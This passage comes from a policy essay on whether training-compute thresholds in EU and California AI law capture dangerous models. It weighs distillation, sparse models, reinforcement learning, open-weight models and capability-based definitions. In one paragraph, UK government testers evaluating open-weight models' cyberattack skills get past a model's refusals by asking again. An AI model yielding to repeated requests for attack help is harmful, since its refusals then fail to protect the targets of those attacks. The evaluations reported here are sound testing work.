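His arithmetic is reasonable. The gap is 50-fold if Grok 4 is the largest run and over 600-fold on the extrapolation, so 100 is a moderate figure. His claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend. The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, from considerably fewer companies, and most startups don't train large models. The claim would be much stronger if a law counted the original training of a freely available model toward the total of every startup that fine-tuned it.

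### Do revenue tests and light duties solve the problem?

The most direct answer to Sacks is to add conditions besides compute. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, on which it based the draft bill, would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill keeps those conditions, a startup with a ten-million-dollar training run would have no obligations under it.

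This protects small firms well, but it does little about over-inclusion because a large company's harmless models remain covered. Epoch's list includes three video generators from OpenAI and Google that Epoch suspects passed 10^25 operations, and video generators are unlikely to help anyone with a pathogen. The revenue test is also a fixed number, so more companies will pass $500 million as AI sales rise, much as more models pass 10^26 operations. This gives some support to Sacks's "eventually", although a company with that much revenue can at least afford the paperwork.

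Supporters of compute cutoffs also argue that covering a model unnecessarily does little harm when the duties are light. The Commerce Department's proposed survey, for instance, would have taken each company about two months of one person's work a year, and few developers would abandon a model to avoid that work.

Duties tend to grow while the cutoff stays the same. Illinois's SB 315 added outside audits to the transparency rules that California and New York already had. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* (2026) still calls it "not a particularly burdensome bill", partly because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their support is good evidence that large companies can manage audits, but weak evidence that others can. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, goes further by including licensing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), notes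 that full licensing applies only above very high levels of revenue and AI spending, and that a critic had already objected that the regulator could change those levels. A cutoff that was acceptable for a reporting duty may not be acceptable for licensing, so legislators who add duties ought to reconsider who must meet them.

### When an older model is still dangerous

Many apparent false positives may not be false positives. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon keeps that ability after a better model is released. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* raises the underlying question of whether risk depends on the absolute amount of compute used to train a model or on how that amount compares with the largest training run.

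Whether an older model remains dangerous probably depends on the type of harm. With cyberattacks, defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older model would exploit, so the older model may become less dangerous over time. Human bodies can't be patched like software, and defences against a new pathogen take much longer to build. An older model's uplift also depends on what else is available. It adds little if anyone can get the same help from a better model, but it may add a lot if the better models refuse such requests and the older one is free to download and run without safeguards.

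Models trained at the cutoff also become more capable each year, because algorithmic efficiency improves. Epoch cites estimates that it improves between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 would be as capable as one trained with between 6 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^28 operations in 2025. Even the low end of that range is more compute than Grok 3 was trained with. A model could therefore be far behind the frontier in 2028 and still be more capable than any model that existed when California put the 10^26 cutoff into law.

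## How can a model below the cutoff be dangerous?

Better methods make models trained with 10^26 operations more capable each year, and they also let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. A fixed cutoff can therefore impose duties on developers of mediocre models above it while missing newer models below it that can do things only the largest models could do a few years earlier. Developers can get below the cutoff in several ways, and the rules for counting compute cover only some of them.

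### Falling compute requirements

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Researchers measure it by fixing the level and tracking how much the required compute falls. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, as the fixed level. By 2019, developers could match that accuracy with one forty-fourth of the compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

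Language models seem to be improving faster, though estimates vary a lot. The usual figure is threefold a year, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho that covered 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training. A later paper from some of the same researchers, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. They first used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that capability depends on compute like this:

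C = k × log F + b

C is capability and F is training compute. The slope, k, is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and C stays the same, the natural logarithm of F must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, so a model needs only about a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability a year later.

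The estimated improvement depends heavily on the slope, k. It is fivefold a year with the slope from the first Llama generation, fourfold with the second, and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also left out distilled models, so their estimate doesn't include one of the quickest ways to save compute.

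A much higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It measures how fast the minimum training compute needed to match a given score falls after some model first reaches that score. Gains from distillation and post-training both count. This is closer to what a lawmaker needs to know, because a dangerous ability reproduced with little compute is a problem however the developer did it.

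The data behind it are limited, though. Yearly rates for individual score levels range from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and critics in the comments on the analysis pointed out that developers may tune newer models to do well on the benchmarks. The author forecast a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews the whole literature, estimates tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50, and says that most of the gain probably comes from better training data.

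Dividing 10^26 by the yearly rate once for each year that passes shows what these rates mean for a cutoff. Over three years, the total divisor is 27 at a threefold rate and 216 at a sixfold rate.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |

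The rate in the last row is hard to believe over three years. After a little over two years at that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model with the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Catch-up can be very fast for a few months after a breakthrough and then slow down. But even the slowest rate in the table is a problem for the law, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall from the American cutoff to the European one in about two years.

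Grok 3 provides a real example. It took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train and, in MIRI's data, scored between 45 and 50 on an index that averages ten common benchmarks. Seven months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the same index. Epoch's estimate for its training, quoted in the same discussion, is 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of Grok 3's. V3.2-Exp is therefore below both cutoffs even though it scored higher than Grok 3, which is above both. The comparison flatters DeepSeek, because many people think xAI used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and a benchmark average doesn't measure danger. Still, a cutoff that ranks these two models by risk probably puts them in the wrong order.

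### Sparse models

DeepSeek saves some compute by using a mixture-of-experts design. Only the active parameters count in the formula for training compute, so even a very large model can have a modest total.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Suppose that a developer trained a model of that shape on 30 trillion tokens (a hypothetical figure):

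6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 9 × 10^24

That is just under the European cutoff. If every parameter were used for every token, the total would be 1.8 × 10^26, above the American cutoff.

The lower number is the correct count, since the developer performed only that many operations. But a sparse model usually performs better than a conventional model with the same training compute, because its other parameters store knowledge that it can use when processing relevant tokens. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post that compares recent models, guesses that greater sparsity helps about as much as doubling the compute. On that guess, the hypothetical model would perform like a conventional one trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the European cutoff. The same post estimates that two actual sparse models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, were each trained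 with about 3 × 10^24 operations.

A doubling is small compared with the other savings in this section. It matters mostly near the cutoff, where the hypothetical developer could add another four trillion tokens before reaching 10^25.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has already used. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) use a more cautious figure for policy, assuming that distillation reduces training compute by up to about tenfold. Even a tenfold reduction would bring a model that needed 9 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch just below the American cutoff.

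Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of training text and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token, and training the small model takes about 5 × 10^22. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer would count both, for a total of roughly 9 × 10^23. It would not count the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is over forty times as much.

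The Commission's exception is open to criticism, but it would be hard to replace. If all of the parent model's training compute counted towards a distilled model's total, nearly every small model that learned from a large one would be above the cutoff, including many customer-service chatbots. The developer also might not be able to calculate the total, if a competitor owns the parent and keeps its training compute secret.

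Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related method, model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. They estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a model that would have needed 4 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch would need just under 10^26, even if the developer counted both stages.

### Reinforcement learning after the main run

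In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 but very likely used less training compute, although the exact numbers are uncertain (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025). According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training if it had followed the pattern of earlier generations, each about a hundred times larger than the last.

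Reinforcement learning can let a model below the cutoff match the performance of one above it. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. Then they found ways to train models to reason through problems at length, and a little extra post-training could replace a lot of pre-training. Epoch estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In its illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The same saving would reduce a model's total compute from 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American cutoff, to about 2.2 × 10^25, less than a quarter of the cutoff.

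OpenAI could have applied the new training to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because experiments on large models take longer and it faced pressure from rivals, especially in coding. These commercial reasons would explain the choice even if OpenAI wasn't trying to stay under a legal threshold.

GPT-5 is not the only example. Epoch AI also found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The American cutoff of 10^26 operations is about five times GPT-4's total, so these models were probably below it while they were among the best in the world. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than they did but did not clearly beat them on benchmarks.

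California requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A company that qualified as a frontier developer because of one very large model would owe no report on a smaller, more capable one unless that model also passed 10^26.

Counting reinforcement learning compute, as California does, helps less than it seems to. In Epoch's illustration, post-training is a small part of total compute either way, and the total falls because the developer needs less pre-training. Counting it will matter more as post-training grows. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute could be growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon match pre-training and then reach the limits of the developer's budget. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, so the gap that GPT-5 exposed may be partly temporary.

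### More computation for each answer

A user can also make up for limited training by letting a model work longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can typically replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute can replace as much as a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. If they are right, a user who pays for the extra inference could get a model trained with 10^24 operations to do some of the work of one trained with 10^26.

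A single user may be able to spend far more computation on an answer at little cost. A model with 49 billion active parameters performs about 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens. A thousand times that is 10^17 operations, which would take one A100 chip roughly five minutes at its peak speed. That expense would be negligible for an attacker who needs one good answer, though it would be ruinous for a company offering a free chatbot to millions of customers.

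A training cutoff can't easily account for the compute a model uses at inference, because the developer doesn't know before training how long people will let the model think, and that varies by request. Pistillo and Villalobos nonetheless recommend that regulators take inference into account. A regulator could do that when deciding how to test a finished model, but it's hard to see how inference would fit into a definition that developers have to apply before training.

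### Specialised biological models

A model that works only with proteins or DNA can help someone design a pathogen even if it took very little compute to train. The 2023 executive order therefore gave such models their own lower cutoff of 10^23 operations.

California's law has no such figure, and lowering its general threshold would not cover these models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model must be a foundation model, which means it is trained on broad data, has general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins does not qualify, however much compute is used to train it. The European rules for general-purpose models are similarly limited. Heim and Koessler accept that low-compute models can pose serious risks and expect other kinds of regulation to deal with some of them, which is reasonable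 if that regulation exists.

### What each rule counts

The two main counting rules differ most on synthetic data, which is training text or other material that a model generates. The introduction to the EU's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities whose compute counts toward the total. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. The table compares both rules with the changes Pistillo and Villalobos propose.

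| Source of capability | California | European Union | Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer** | Counted | Counted | Count it in the US once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| **Generating synthetic data** | Not mentioned | Generally counted | – |
| **Training the parent of a distilled model** | Not mentioned, probably not counted | Not counted | Allow for a saving of up to tenfold |
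| **Expanding a smaller model** | Probably counted, as a material modification | Probably counted | Also allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| **Inference by users** | Not counted | Not counted | Take it into account |
| **Better algorithms and cleaner data** | No adjustment | No automatic adjustment | – |

The 15% figure comes from evidence that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos were writing about the 2023 executive order, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Their figure now looks too lenient, because GPT-5's success came from reinforcement learning that, at the old ratio, would have been about 1% of total training compute.

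Their other proposals would adjust the count of operations to estimate how much those operations contributed to a model's capability. If a developer distilled its model, for example, the regulator might multiply the total by ten. This would catch more of the capable models, but developers and regulators could dispute a multiplier of "up to tenfold" in every case, so compute would lose much of its appeal as a measure.

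A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The number of operations needed to qualify would have fallen automatically as methods improved. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and the final bill went back to a plain number of operations.

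Both the EU and California can change their cutoffs. In the EU, 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate a model below it and can amend the cutoff to account for algorithmic improvements. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition, according to the copy of the law in AGORA. But the law directs it to keep the term "frontier model" for models at the frontier, and to prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. These instructions point towards a higher compute cutoff, which would leave more of the capable smaller models outside the law.

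Heim and Koessler admit that it isn't obvious whether a cutoff should be raised or lowered. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but a growing number of small developers are above it, which is a reason to raise it.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once copies are in circulation, and users can often undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. An open-weight model below the cutoff would therefore be subject to fewer practical controls as well as fewer legal duties.

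In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, compared the cyberattack skills of leading open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered two open-weight models, both Chinese, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse. Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

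The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards did little to stop the testers, who asked again when V4-Pro sometimes refused a task. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated both open models because it did not try to draw out their best performance.

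The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, reached a similar result for general ability. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Whether these two models show that dangerous systems escape the cutoff depends on how much compute went into them. The closest guide for V4-Pro is DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek would have had to increase its training compute 2.6-fold to reach the European cutoff and 26-fold to reach California's. V4-Pro came out about seven months later. If DeepSeek's training compute grew fivefold a year, like that of frontier models generally, it would have reached almost exactly the European cutoff of 10^25 FLOP in that time. So V4-Pro is probably below California's cutoff and could be on either side of the European one. We can infer little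 about GLM-5.2 from this, because a different company built it with its own methods.

California's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, would probably not apply to Z.ai in 2026 even if GLM-5.2 took well over 10^26 operations to train. Those duties apply only to large frontier developers, and CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the amount that puts a company in that category.

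### Do new dangers still appear first in the largest runs?

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, predicted much of this in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that many of the most effective techniques for improving models add little or nothing to training compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer based on her essay, predicts that a growing number of models well below the cutoffs will outperform models above them. It suggests adjusting the cutoffs over time and using measures other than compute.

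The primer points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. This is a good argument against judging models by size, but a weaker one against judging them by training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B with about 7 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as OpenAI used for the much larger GPT-3. Developers often keep a model small so they can use the compute to train it on more data.

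Heim and Koessler replied that the essay lacked nuance about what a cutoff is for. They argued that a cutoff is a first filter, so it only needs to include the models in which new dangers are likely to appear. Developers with the most compute can also use better methods, so the leading models keep improving while smaller models catch up with earlier ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that monitoring frontier models gives people time to understand a new ability, and prepare defences if necessary, before it spreads.

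Research on algorithms gives this reply some support. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade came from innovations that help more as compute increases. In one comparison, reported by Epoch AI, replacing an older design with the transformer, which underlies today's language models, cut the compute needed 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, the developers who use the most compute gain the most from each advance. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the American cutoff, so applying the results to frontier models is very speculative.

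Events since 2024 support Hooker's narrower claim that training compute is a poor guide to which model is best. GPT-5 very likely outperformed a model with more training compute, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the field with less than 10^26 operations, and V3.2-Exp beat Grok 3 with less than 1% of its training compute. A regulator who examined only models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 2025 would have missed several of the models most worth testing.

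Her critics have the stronger case on where new dangers first appear. AISI has tested cyber capabilities since 2023, and closed models have led throughout. Two of the largest jumps it has recorded came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's finding that open models lag by four to seven months does not show that they will match those jumps as quickly. When AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be part of the reason. A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs, which contain less about writing attack code if that other model refuses to write it.

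The reply to Hooker strictly requires that the jumps came from the largest training runs, and none of this proves that they did. They came from companies with enormous computing resources, but those companies don't always put the most compute into their best model. While GPT-5's final run shrank, OpenAI's total spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of that went on experiments, which estimates of a model's training compute usually leave out. So a company's overall computing budget may predict where a new danger will appear better than the size of any one run does.

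The head start is also short. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier capability will be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. California's reports on catastrophic risk may well describe a dangerous new ability when it first appears at OpenAI or Anthropic, but within a year people may be able to download a model with the same ability whose developer never had to report anything.

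## What would a definition based on capabilities say?

A law that defined frontier models by what they can do could cover that downloadable model, however little compute went into it. Lawmakers would still have to choose the wording, and existing laws, bills and company policies offer four kinds.

| A model qualifies if it | Example |
|---|---|
| matches the best models of its time | "High-impact capabilities" in the EU's AI Act |
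| matches a fixed reference model | The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 |
| has a named harmful ability | President Biden's executive order of 2023 |
| reaches a level in a developer's safety policy | OpenAI's High and Critical, Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 |

The choice determines what testers have to measure and whether the law covers more models as the technology improves. It also affects whether a developer can tell in advance that its model will qualify.

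### Matching the best models of the day

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this level to rise over time.

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter the class. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

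A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to the class, but a model trained with less can still belong if it is capable enough. Its developer might struggle to find out whether it does, because the Commission had not yet specified the tools and benchmarks for assessing capabilities when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. Developers had to notify the Commission only if their model passed the compute cutoff or if they heavily modified a model already in the class.

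A developer must send this notification within two weeks of passing the cutoff or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must keep monitoring the total, because later training could push it over.

The developer can contest the presumption in the same notification, but it has to supply the evidence. It can use benchmark scores or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of those scores. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute is above the cutoff, so the presumption should be easier to rebut at 1.2 × 10^25 than at 2 × 10^26. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, they end when it notifies the developer, but they can return if the facts change.

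This right of rebuttal is the Act's main remedy for over-inclusion. The developer of a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and well behind the best of 2026 should have a good case. But the Act allows rebuttal only "exceptionally", and each developer must argue its case separately. If the median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 is roughly right, these exceptions could become common.

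The second route, designation, addresses under-inclusion. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the size of the model and its training data, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, and also benchmark results and the number of users. A model could therefore qualify partly because of its number of users, which is not a capability.

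The Commission can also amend the compute cutoff, add benchmarks and update the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation under the AI Act. Article 51 requires it to do this whenever the thresholds need changing to reflect the state of the art, although the Commission judges when that is. The cutoff was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public confirmation that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal or designated a model. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only that August. It first used them formally later that month, to request information about safety, security, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Little can be inferred about rebuttals from the lack of public cases, because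 developers submit notifications through a confidential European Commission platform. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published, but the list need not show which developers successfully rebutted their inclusion.

Anyone applying the definition without the compute presumption would have to decide what "the most advanced models" are. Suppose that one model is best at programming, another is best at biology and a third comes second in both. Most people would still call the third model one of the most advanced. Under the Commission's guidelines, the test is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which probably includes the third model but leaves the size of the group open. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre had a pool of experts working on methods for classifying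 models (JRC, 2025). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of part of the Act's introduction, a model's full abilities may become clearer once it is on the market, so even good methods may miss something before release.

A relative standard keeps the number of covered models fairly small because it rises as the best models improve. But a model can be dangerous without being among the best. A model released in 2028 might be as useful for making a biological weapon as the best models of 2026, yet too far behind the best models of 2028 to count as having high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, accepts that models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks. One reason it gives is scaffolding, which is software that equips a model with tools and lets it work through a task in steps.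 The Commission could still cover such a model by designating it, but only if it found the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

A developer also can't know how good its rivals' models will be when its own is finished. The compute presumption helps most here, because the developer can calculate its own total compute without knowing anything about its rivals.

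### Matching a fixed reference model

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, at one point used a fixed comparison. Its May 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any that "could reasonably be expected" to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

Because a model had to meet only one of these conditions, the second could only widen the law's coverage.

Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance clause and added a cost floor. To be covered, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices, so the floor could only narrow coverage. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the floor made no difference at first, because training with 10^26 operations already cost more than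 $100 million. But as computing became cheaper, the floor would have exempted models well above 10^26.

The two versions would have diverged quickly. The table below assumes that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024, that prices fall by a factor of 1.3 each year and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Year | Compute needed to qualify, May draft | Compute needed to qualify, final bill |
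|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

By 2027 a model would have needed about 60 times as much compute to be covered by the final bill as by the May draft. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from that year on, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep pace with better methods, a model at that level would still have been exempt because it would have cost about $1.7 million to train.

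In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, a set of comments for the group that Newsom convened after his veto, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) criticise the final bill for letting its definition be updated only for inflation. This is a fair description of the cost floor, but it overlooks the agency's power to change the compute figure.

The May draft's reference model also posed a practical problem, because no known model was trained with more than 10^26 operations until Grok 3 in 2025. Testers would have had to estimate how well a 2024 model trained with that much compute would have performed, which depends heavily on who trained it. A legislature could avoid this problem by naming a real model and a list of tests.

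A fixed reference holds the required capability constant, so the number of qualifying models keeps growing. At threefold improvement a year, 10^23 operations would be enough to qualify after a little over six years. Covering so many models makes sense if the reference model was dangerous in itself. If legislators were mainly worried about new and poorly understood abilities, covering them all would be a waste of time by then.

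The phrase "could reasonably be expected" would at least have let developers work out before training whether the definition would cover their model. They could have used scaling laws and results from smaller models, though cases near the threshold would have been hard to judge. A model that turned out much better than anyone could have predicted might not have been covered, because the clause depended on reasonable expectations.

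### Naming a harmful ability

A definition can describe the danger itself instead of comparing a model with others. The 2023 executive order, for example, referred to making CBRN weapons substantially easier for non-experts to obtain. *Legal Considerations* calls this a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold, because the model had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk. The order specified the types of risk but did not quantify their severity.

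This wording could cover a small biological model that any general compute cutoff would miss, but only if lawmakers left out the order's conditions on size and training data.

Testers would have to measure performance on the dangerous task, or on a safe substitute, and compare it with a baseline. The choice of baseline determines whether the standard changes over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of novices can complete a task with a search engine and 25% can with a new model. Five years later that model is freely available, and a newer one raises the figure to 27%. The newer model adds 22 percentage points over the search engine, but only two over everything people can already use. If a law uses the phrase "substantially easier" without specifying a baseline, whoever applies the law has to choose one.

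The Frontier Model Forum describes a variation called an outcome-based threshold, citing a Meta policy. The developer starts with an outcome it considers intolerable, works out how someone could use a model to cause it, and tests whether its own model could "uniquely enable" that scenario. Read literally, "uniquely" makes this a very lenient standard, because if two companies had models with the same dangerous ability, neither model would cross the threshold.

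A definition based on capabilities gives developers the least advance notice, because a particular skill can appear suddenly. *Legal Considerations* points out that a law could still regulate models after training and before release.

### Using a developer's own levels

AI companies have written some of the most detailed descriptions of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sets High and Critical levels for each type of danger it tracks most closely. Anthropic uses CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. In outline, the levels are:

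| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI High, biological and chemical** | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats |
| **OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical** | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process for a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| **Anthropic CB-1** | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known types of weapon |
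| **Anthropic CB-2** | Significantly help more capable groups to make and use new weapons, with potential damage far beyond past catastrophes |
| **OpenAI High, cyber** | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| **OpenAI Critical, cyber** | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |

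OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological levels are similar but not interchangeable. Both reserve the higher level mainly for new weapons, but OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that can produce a known, regulated threat entirely on its own. Under Anthropic's wording, that model might reach only CB-1. OpenAI also measures a model's help at the High biological level against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as people get access to better AI.

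Companies use these levels to decide when to add safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Neither level determines whether a law applies. In California, compute and revenue determine which companies must publish a framework and follow it, and the levels matter legally only once a company is subject to that requirement.

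A law that defined its coverage by these levels would let companies change its scope by editing their policies. The law could cite one dated version of a policy, but legislators would still have to choose between companies whose levels don't match. Companies would get no better advance notice than with any other named ability, except that each would know exactly how it intends to run the test.

Governments have shown some interest in setting such levels themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to define thresholds too. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, take the governments' announcement as a sign that regulators were willing to challenge limits that companies set for themselves.

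More than two years later, Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that even the meaning of "frontier" still depended partly on developers' own criteria. Developers also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Developers' levels would then be easier to compare, though the companies would still set them.

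### With or without safeguards?

A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even though the underlying model could do so. Whether that model meets a capability definition depends on whether the test counts a refusal as inability.

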